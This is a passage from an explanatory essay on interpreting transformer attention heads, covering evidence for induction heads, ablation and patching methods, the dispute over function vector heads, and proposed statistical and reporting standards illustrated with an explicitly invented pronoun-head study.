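With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise the matrices by their eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that stays on the same line, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses the vector's direction. A matrix's eigenvalues sum to the same total as its diagonal entries. In the two-layer model, both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues for every induction head.

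This check tests more than the criterion used to select the heads. Elhage and colleagues chose these heads because their keys depended strongly on an earlier head, but a strong dependence could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. The selection also didn't require the OV circuits to copy.

Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and attending to the first changes their scores by 5 and −3, while attending to the second changes them by 3 and −1. Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 2, but attending to the second token makes the first more likely. The eigenvalues are good evidence about a head's overall tendency, but researchers interested in particular tokens have to check the matrix entries for those tokens.

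Some mathematical work also addresses why training produces these weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a minimal task and a modified transformer. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and finds in experiments that only three of these dimensions account for the induction head. Within those three, the time until the head appears grows roughly with the square of the input length. The proof covers a much simpler setting than a language model, so it can't predict when induction heads will appear in one.

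### Scoring heads on random tokens

Analysing the weights becomes impractical in models with feed-forward layers, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times and compute two scores. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention a head gives to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. A head that spread its attention evenly would score no more than about 0.04. The copying score measures whether the head's output makes the token it attends to more likely.

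Each score is an average over only ten sequences. This small sample matters less than it would with ordinary text, because the sequences contain 750 repeated tokens in total and random tokens don't share a topic or style. In small models without feed-forward layers, both scores agreed well with the weight-based measures. This is a good reason to trust the scores in larger models, although nobody had checked the weights there.

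A head must score high on both prefix matching and copying to qualify as an induction head. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads would produce the same stripe as an induction head but make the repeated token less likely, much like the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small.

### What happens during training

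Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token, so a larger gap means the model benefits more from the additional text.

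They studied 34 models, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly between one and five billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the loss gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. With a gap of 0.4, a model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

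The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads should cause. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During this period, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted "Dursley" again.

The coincidence in timing is striking, but the 34 models are not independent evidence. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order. For the larger models, they had only 14 or 15 saved versions from training, too few to time the changes precisely. The coincidence could also have a common cause. If models learn to combine attention layers at this point, they may acquire induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

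To test the connection more directly, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The key at "lamp" can now contain "green" without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers predicted the result from the mechanism. But smeared keys help any head that uses the preceding token, so some of the improvement may come from heads that don't perform induction.

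### Ablation

Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on saved versions of their small models, setting one head's output to zero each time. In the models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

Removing one of the other heads usually increased the measured in-context learning. This can happen even when the model gets worse, because the measure is a difference between two losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th. If removing a head raises these to 3.5 and 2.9, the model is worse at both positions, but the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6.

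The results also depend on what the researcher holds fixed. In their main analysis, Olsson and colleagues recorded all attention weights from an intact run and reused them during the ablation. If they removed a previous-token head, the induction head would still attend to the right token, so the previous-token head could appear unimportant even though the induction head depends on it. A full ablation, which lets later attention weights change, would reveal this dependence.

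Setting a head's output to zero can cause a different problem. If one entry of the output normally varies between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a 0 there and may fail for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, here 5, which removes the variation but keeps the usual level. The average comes from a particular dataset, so it may still be unusual for a given input.

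Other heads can also hide the effect of ablating a head. If two heads both copy "lamp", ablating each separately may suggest that neither matters. Researchers can check for this by ablating whole groups of heads, but they have to know which heads belong together.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a more specific test in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their work. He replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns and measured how much of the performance lost through ablation these patterns recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The simple stripe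 therefore describes most of what the induction head's attention contributes in these models.

For models with feed-forward layers, the ablation evidence is weaker because a head can also affect the output through those layers. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their largest models, where the computing cost would have been much higher. They grade their evidence as follows:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
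|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Activation patching

Activation patching, which Méloux and colleagues used to score the edges of circuits, also works on a single head. A researcher could run a model on "green lamp seven green" and "green door seven green", then insert the induction head's output at the last token of the second run into the same position in the first. If the model now predicts "door" instead of "lamp", the head's output carries the information that determines the prediction.

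Patching results depend heavily on the choice of inputs. If the second sequence were "red lamp seven red", the head would copy "lamp" in both runs, so patching its output would change little even if the model relied on the head completely. Like zero ablation, patching can also create a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

Patching and ablation can give different results for the same head. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, removing one has no effect, but patching its working output into a run where both fail restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, removing either one destroys the answer, and patching in only one doesn't restore it. A researcher therefore learns more by using both methods than by repeating one.

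### How much induction heads explain

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, dispute that induction heads drive few-shot learning, which is the more common meaning of "in-context learning". They gave each model ten examples of a task, such as pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by a new input, and measured how often it produced the right output. Olsson and colleagues had deliberately used a broader measure, the improvement in predictions over the course of a text.

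Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. They found the latter with a form of activation patching. They shuffled the outputs in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and then replaced one head's activation with its average over intact prompts. If $f$ is the model's output for the correct answer, the head's score is

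$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\text{shuffled prompt, head patched}) - f(\text{shuffled prompt}).$$

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It identified induction heads by their attention alone, using 1,000 repeated random sequences. In each model, it took the top 2% of heads on the induction score and the top 2% on the function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. The scores were still related, since function vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

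When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without regard to their function vector scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. But when they spared the top 2% of function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters had about the same effect as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. They used mean ablation and report that other kinds of ablation gave similar results.

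This is strong evidence that these larger models can perform few-shot tasks without most of their literal induction heads, but weaker evidence that induction contributes nothing. When the researchers spare a head that acts as both an induction head and a function vector head, they count it as a function vector head, even if its contribution comes from induction. The comparison also somewhat favours function vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by using different tasks for scoring and testing.

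The broader measure gave different results. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss gap more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had no clear effect compared with removing random heads. This is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' ablations, which had strong effects in small models. The two studies used different kinds of ablation and different models, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

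*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also found large effects on artificial token sequences that a model could predict only by learning from the context. Setting all induction heads to zero left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performing at chance. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference, so the unnatural zeros alone probably didn't cause the damage. These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because copying earlier tokens is far more useful on such sequences than on a task like translating a new word.

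Induction may also matter during training even if the finished model no longer depends on it. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads started out with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and they never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction helps the model learn the function vector mechanism, but to test this they would have to prevent induction heads from forming.

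### Fuzzy induction

The induction score counts only exact repetitions, but larger models also have heads that match similar tokens. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that, during translation, attends to the next word's counterpart in the other language. Another head matched lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention from the colons went to earlier lines of the same type, compared with roughly 25% expected by chance. Both heads also had high prefix-matching scores on random tokens, so they met the literal definition of an induction head.

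Luger and colleagues examined such a head in more detail in Claude Haiku 3.5. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't appeared before, so the head can't be matching a repeated token. QK attributions showed that a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Although this matching was fuzzy, the OV circuit then copied the line break, as it would in literal induction.

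The researchers found other heads that match antonyms, words in different languages, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Early layers mostly perform literal induction, while fuzzy forms like these are more common in the middle layers. A score based on identical tokens misses fuzzy matches, and random tokens contain few rhymes or translations to match. A head with a low score therefore rarely performs literal induction, but it may still perform fuzzy induction.

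In the dispute about few-shot learning, Yin and Steinhardt's results apply most clearly to literal induction. They chose their induction heads by literal matching, which could have missed fuzzy induction heads. Some of those might even be among the function vector heads.

### Do the same heads appear in other models?

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in all the multi-layer models they studied. In the small models without feed-forward layers, the heads formed in the last layer, while in the models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the layers. Someone who found an induction head in one model could therefore expect to find one in another, but not at the same layer and head number.

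Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes several senses in which two models can have "the same" head. The heads may perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions or interact with other parts of the model in the same way. He compared when and where previous-token heads appeared in 36 models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models came in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each starting from different random weights.

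For each head, Trott calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it, using sentences from ten English stories. In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention began to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest-scoring head in each model explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

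The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest models, for example, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. This matters little for induction as long as the previous-token head is in an earlier layer than the induction head.

Larger models also reached higher peaks of previous-token attention. Part of this difference could come from Trott's measure, which takes the maximum over all heads. The 410-million-parameter version has 384 heads and the 70-million-parameter version has 48, so the larger model has eight times as many chances to produce an extreme value. The number of heads is less likely to explain why the curves rise at nearly the same time.

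Trott measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to predictions, so he calls them "putative" previous-token heads. His models all belong to the Pythia family and were trained on the same data. His results make it reasonable to expect that a new Pythia training run would develop such heads at a similar point in training. Other architectures and datasets would have to be tested separately, although the timing fits what Olsson and colleagues found for induction heads in different models.

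### Why induction was easier to test than most patterns

The induction hypothesis identifies the correct token for almost every row of a repeated random sequence, so a computer can generate as many tests as a researcher wants and score them without human judgement. Most claims made from heatmaps can't be tested this way. To test whether a head links pronouns to the nouns they stand for, someone has to annotate real sentences, because a sequence of random tokens has no correct answer.

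The induction head hypothesis describes a mechanism as well as a pattern, so Olsson and colleagues could predict that smeared keys would help a one-layer model, and Elhage and colleagues knew which matrices to examine. Researchers can't derive a comparable prediction about the weights from the claim that a head "tracks the subject of the sentence" until someone proposes how the head does it.

Trott suggests that induction heads are good candidates for appearing across models because they work with tokens, the units a language model processes, and directly help it predict the next one. Other tasks leave more room for variation. Wen and colleagues' bracket models solved the same task with very different attention maps, and the circuits researchers find for a task can change considerably with the sample of inputs.

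Literal induction is also simple enough to study in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, where each head's contribution to the output is nearly additive. Luger and colleagues describe induction as a clean case for their tool. For the head that singles out foreign cities, they had no rule for which token it should attend to in ordinary text. Without such a rule, a researcher can't score the head the way Olsson and colleagues scored induction heads.

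## Standards for a study that relies on attention maps

Olsson and colleagues wrote a rule for scoring induction heads, and researchers can often do the same for another kind of head, such as one in a language model that attends from "she" to "Anna". The evidence they then need depends on what they want to claim about the head.

| Kind of claim | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | At "she", the head gave "Anna" 0.4 of its attention | The weights for that text, with the model, layer and head |
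| Explanatory | The head's output at "she" affected the model's next word | An intervention on the head while the model processes that text |
| General | The head usually attends from pronouns to the people they refer to | The success rate on a random sample from a named population |
| General and explanatory | The model uses the head to work out whom pronouns refer to | Interventions across such a sample, compared with interventions on other heads |

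Joshi and colleagues set similar limits for research on refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If the activations in a layer predict refusal, the layer contains information about it but may not compute it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, other mechanisms may also be involved, and the change may not have the same effect on new kinds of prompts.

### Writing a claim that could turn out false

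In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers rely too much on pictures that feel convincing. They discuss single neurons and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that a method rates as important. They cite an experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same picture after the researchers reset all of the model's weights. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, often produced a similar picture.

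Their remedy is to state a hypothesis that a test could contradict, and they show how to strengthen a weak one. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some means little unless researchers know how many to expect by chance. A better version predicts that removing these neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns across many neurons, and a result that would favour that rival.

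Suppose a researcher starts from a similarly weak claim about attention. She has five heatmaps from a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In each, a head in layer 6 attends from a pronoun to the name it refers back to, its antecedent, and she concludes that the head links pronouns to their antecedents. (This study and its results are invented.)

To redesign the study, she first writes a rule that a program can score. At "he", "she", "him", "her" or "his", the head should give more weight to a name for the right person than to any other person's name earlier in the passage. For a name with several tokens, she uses the weight on the last one, because under a causal mask the name's earlier tokens can't contain information about the whole name. She excludes the attention sink on the first token from the comparison but reports its weight.

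The researcher also decides what result would count against the claim, such as a success rate below 80%, and states a rival hypothesis, that the head simply attends to the most recent name. She posts a dated copy of this plan online before she looks at any new text.

Her population is these five pronouns in English Wikipedia articles, in passages that name the antecedent and at least one other person. If she didn't require the other person, many passages would contain only one name and the head couldn't fail on them. She excludes "it", which often refers to nothing, as in "it is raining". She also excludes fiction and conversation, so the results won't support claims about them.

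### Choosing the head and drawing the sample

The researcher picks 100 articles, takes one pronoun from each and scores all 144 heads on them. She may use the original five heatmaps only to help write the rule. She keeps the head with the highest score but discards the score, which is probably too high. If every head were right half the time, independently of the others, the best of the 144 would still get about 63 of the 100 pronouns right.

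She then checks whether the choice of head depends on the sample, as Méloux and colleagues recommend for circuits. They tentatively suggest a threshold of 0.8 for the average overlap between resamples, using at least 100 bootstrap resamples. For a single head, the overlap between two resamples is 1 if they select the same head and 0 if they don't. If one head is selected in 90% of resamples, the average overlap is at least 0.9², or 0.81, which just meets the threshold. If she were selecting ten heads, two resamples would need to share nine of them to meet it. They would then have nine heads in common out of 11 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.82, while sharing eight would give only 0.67.

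For the test, she draws new articles at random and again takes one pronoun from each, so that the passages are close to independent. If she expects a success rate of about 90% and wants a margin of 5 points either way, she needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 passages.

A purely random sample would contain few difficult cases, in which the text names someone else between the antecedent and the pronoun. Suppose these make up 20% of the population, a share she can estimate from a corpus with annotated references. In the other 80%, the antecedent is the last person named before the pronoun. Only about 28 of 139 random passages would then be difficult, and these are the passages that can distinguish her claim from its rival. She therefore draws 139 passages of each kind and weights the results by each kind's share of the population.

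### Comparing the head with simpler rules

The success rates no longer look good once the researcher separates the difficult passages by whether the person named between the pronoun and its antecedent could also fit the pronoun. For example, "she" could refer to Mary in "Anna told Mary that she" but not to Tom in "Anna told Tom that she".

| Person named between antecedent and pronoun | Share of population | Head | Most recent name | Most recent name that fits |
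|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 135 of 139 (97%) | 100% | 100% |
| Someone who doesn't fit | 12% | 80 of 85 (94%) | 0% | 100% |
| Someone who fits | 8% | 6 of 54 (11%) | 0% | 0% |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | 90% | 80% | 92% |

The head's overall rate of 90%, with a margin of about 3 points, is well above both the 80% she required and the rival rule's 80%. But a slightly better rule, "choose the most recent name that fits the pronoun", reaches 92%, and the head fails in almost all of the passages where that rule fails. The five heatmaps probably contained no such passage. The head is better described as attending to the most recent person who fits the pronoun, who is usually the antecedent.

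*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an imaginary translation model. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so a neuron that responds to doctors would look exactly like one that responds to men. More data of the same kind can't show which description is right, so a researcher has to find or construct inputs for which the two descriptions predict different responses.

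The researcher needs new passages to confirm the new description, and she can construct some of them. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first a higher score. They couldn't see such priorities in their own analysis because they considered one pair of tokens at a time. The researcher can test for one by replacing "Mary" with "Tom" in "Anna told Mary that she" and checking whether the attention moves to "Anna".

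A fixed-offset rule, such as "choose the token nine positions back", is a weak comparison here because the distance to the name varies widely. She should still include one, since a head that follows it would change her conclusion. She also runs the whole search on 20 copies of the model with random weights, and repeats her scoring after pairing each pronoun with a random person from the same passage. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) treats such tests as a minimum and rejects an explanation that still holds after researchers randomise the labels or the weights.

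The part of her claim about pronouns also needs a control. If the head attends to the same name from verbs and adjectives, it tracks a person but has no special role for pronouns. She can score one other randomly chosen word from each passage without running the model again, because the same map already contains the weights.

### Testing whether the attention matters

The researcher also compares the lengths of the value-weighted contributions, in case "Tom" contributes more than "Anna" despite a smaller weight.

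To support an explanatory claim, she needs to measure an outcome that depends on the antecedent. She could end each passage with "The person just mentioned as 'she' is" and measure how much more probable the model makes the right name than the wrong one. She would then replace the head's output at the pronoun with the head's average output and measure the change. Repeating this for ten other heads would take about 3,000 more runs across the 278 passages. If the effect varies between inputs as much as the exact edge scores that Méloux and colleagues measured, even 139 passages would be enough to estimate the average effect to within about 8%.

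Leavitt and Morcos' advice to predict the size of an effect is useful here. If the model relies on the head's attention to identify the person, removing the head should hurt performance more in passages where the head gave the right name more weight. Removing it might improve performance in the 48 passages where the head failed because someone else also fitted the pronoun. If removing the head only disrupted the model in a general way, both results would be unlikely.

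She repeats the test with another kind of replacement, such as the head's output from a passage with the two names swapped. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the intervention because their circuits depended on it. When they altered the inputs with random noise, the overlap between circuits in GPT-2 small varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. A result that appears with only one kind or strength of replacement may still be correct, but readers need to know that it depends on this choice.

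If removing the head has no effect, other heads may have compensated for the loss. Even if removing it has an effect, that doesn't show that a model needs such a head to interpret pronouns. Leavitt and Morcos argue similarly that ablation can show whether a trained network relies on neurons that respond selectively to one class of image, but not whether it had to develop them. When they trained networks with a penalty against this selectivity, the networks worked about as well, and sometimes better.

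### Repeating the study and publishing the results

To make a claim about a kind of model, a researcher must study more than one model of that kind. Trott notes that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so the researcher should repeat the search in each new model. If the search finds a head that passes the test in each of the nine Pythia training runs of one size, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least 72% of such runs would produce one.

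She then publishes every result, including the 57 passages where the head didn't follow the original rule. For the figures in the main text, she has a program choose a few successes and a few failures at random. If passages are 200 tokens long, this head's full maps for all 278 take up about 45 megabytes, so storage is no reason to leave them out. The scores of the other 143 heads should also be in the data, because readers need to know what a search covered to judge it.

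Readers also need to be able to check her labels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers, and its released files give the relevant passages and a justification for each judgement. A similar record for pronouns would show where annotators disagreed about the antecedent and how she resolved each case.

### Testing a description against every example

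A sample of 278 passages can easily miss a rare exception. Luger and colleagues suggest a more thorough test for heads in general. A researcher writes a description of the head, then checks every example in the dataset for any that don't fit it. A language model could do the checking.

Even a fairly accurate grader can give a very misleading exception rate. Suppose 2% of 10,000 examples break the description, and the grader notices 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the examples that fit. It would flag 180 real exceptions and 490 false ones, so the apparent exception rate would be 6.7% and nearly three quarters of the flagged examples would be mistakes. If the researcher knows both error rates, she can correct the estimate:

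$$\text{true exception rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If she believed the rate was 4%, she would get an exception rate of about 3%. She would have to check about 1,800 examples by hand to measure a false alarm rate of 5% to within one point. A grader is therefore more useful for finding exceptions for her to read than for counting them.

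Other errors are harder to correct. A grader who sees where the head attended before deciding whom a pronoun refers to may find a reason to count the head's target as correct. The researcher can avoid this by having the grader label the antecedent from the text alone and using a program to compare the label with the attention weights. The grader may also make the same mistakes as the head. If both favour the most recent name, many of their wrong answers will match, and the description will appear to have fewer exceptions than it does.

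A grader that sees only words can also report exceptions that aren't real. In Luger and colleagues' Zambia text, the head attended to an "a" because an earlier head had stored information about Zambia there. A grader would reasonably count this as an exception to any description about places. But a description as vague as "attends to relevant content" would have almost no exceptions. To detect this vagueness, the researcher can give the grader examples from a different head. If the description fits those just as well, it is too broad to be informative.

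The examples also have to include those where the head does little, because top-activating examples leave out any pronoun it ignored.

### Standards that researchers have already proposed

The standard most machine-learning researchers encounter is the paper checklist of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. NeurIPS asks authors whether their claims match how far their results can be expected to generalise. A paper that makes a general claim about pronouns from five heatmaps would not meet this standard. NeurIPS also asks for error bars or other statistical information on the main experiments, and for an explanation of what the error bars cover and how they were calculated.

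The explanation is especially important for attention maps. The 3-point margin in the pronoun study covers only the choice of passages, not disagreements between annotators, other training runs or the wording of the rule. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric error bars that extend beyond possible values. For a head that succeeds on nine of ten inputs, the usual symmetric formula gives a range from 71% to 109%.

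NeurIPS rejects submissions without a checklist, but authors may answer "no" and explain that error bars would take too much computing. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, as NeurIPS (2026) repeats in the reviewing guidelines for one of its tracks. The checklist therefore mainly requires authors to disclose what they did. It also includes a question about whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, counting failed ones. The answer could reveal a search that took a lot of computing, but looking through 144 heatmaps takes almost none, so authors should also report how many heads they examined.

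Interpretability researchers have proposed requirements that address the problems of attention maps more directly. Leavitt and Morcos call for baselines and, for methods meant to help people, experiments with people. They cite one such experiment, in which saliency maps didn't help participants predict a model's answers to questions about images. Researchers who present attention maps to users as explanations could run the same test.

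Méloux and colleagues focus on whether a finding holds under other reasonable choices in the analysis. Trott's study shows why this matters for attention weights. When he used a second measure, which compares previous-token attention with each token's attention to itself, his results on when previous-token heads develop stayed the same, but his results on where they appear changed.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends reporting interventions, thresholds, data and code in a structured form, so that an auditor can recompute the statistics. It also recommends testing a method first on a model whose mechanism is known. Tracr can produce such models by turning a program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher could check whether her code finds the right head in a transformer built to attend from each pronoun to a particular name, though the code might still fail on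 a model that learned from text.

Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and in their comparison of methods they rate attention as failing on all three. That judgement is too harsh for attention weights in general. Researchers could have falsified the induction hypothesis, they found the same pattern in many models, and they correctly predicted the effect of changing the architecture. The judgement fits the five heatmaps much better, because the claim based on them came with no stated rule, no new data and no prediction.

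### Objections to stricter standards

Adding requirements to a standard doesn't always improve the research. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, whose question about error bars gained further requirements in 2023 and 2024. He accepts that checking whether a result is stable is good. His complaint has some force, since an error bar that covers only the least important source of variation makes a paper look careful without making its claim more reliable. But one of the 2024 additions is that authors should state which variation their error bars cover, which helps readers notice this problem.

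Another objection is that strict rules would discourage exploration. Luger and colleagues encourage anyone who studies attention to spend a few hours looking at heads in an open model, because some intuitions come only from looking. They found the three behaviours of their line width head this way. In the pronoun study, too, the most useful discovery was unplanned and came from reading the failures. The standards need not apply to heatmaps that a researcher publishes as a hypothesis, as long as she says how she chose them.

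Thresholds are harder to defend. Nothing important changes when an average overlap rises from 0.79 to 0.81, and Méloux and colleagues themselves say the field needs a broader discussion before it settles on a value. Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting the measured number along with the threshold. They can also repeat the analysis with several thresholds. Trott did this to find when previous-token attention first rises sharply in training, averaging the results over a range of thresholds from 0.01 to 0.3.

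The tests also rely on assumptions. The annotators may be wrong about an antecedent, an untrained model may be too easy a comparison, and an average output may be unlike what the later layers normally receive. No further test removes all these assumptions, but they differ between tests, so a claim that passes several tests is less likely to have passed only because one assumption was false. Researchers can help by stating each assumption beside the result that depends on it.

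### A reporting checklist and its costs

Most of the steps take little computation because the model computes its attention weights anyway. Trott used a 2022 laptop to measure previous-token attention in 36 models at 16 points in training, or 576 model versions in all. The computing estimates below assume an open model about the size of Trott's.

| What to report | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Model version, layer, head, colour scale and any tokens left out | None |
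| The rule, when the researcher wrote it and what would contradict it | None |
| The population, how she drew the inputs and which ones she excluded | None |
| How many heads and patterns she examined before choosing | None |
| Successes and number of independent texts, with an interval and what it covers | Little computing, but often many labels |
| The same score for simple rules, shuffled labels and untrained copies | Low |
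| Value-weighted contributions next to the attention weights | Low |
| How often the same head wins when she resamples the texts | Low |
| Effects of at least two interventions, compared with those on other heads | Moderate |
| The same search in other training runs or models | High where no suitable models are available |
| All maps, labels and failures as data files | Low |

Labeling usually takes the most work in a small study. If two annotators each spend two minutes on each of the 378 passages in the pronoun study, they need about 25 hours in total. An existing corpus with annotated references would save most of this time, but the researcher would have to study the population the corpus represents. For patterns that depend only on position or repetition, a program can produce the labels without annotators.

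Most groups can run interventions on a single head, but many can't compute exact scores for a whole circuit. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the model per input for each connection, so scoring all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 100 inputs would take about 6.5 million runs. Small groups may be unable to repeat a study on other training runs, because few developers release them and training new ones would cost too much. Trott recommends Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family, for this purpose.

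Any study can name its population, state its rule in advance, report its search and test the chosen head on new random texts. A researcher who can't run interventions can still make a well-supported claim about where a head attends, and leave open what the model does with the information there.
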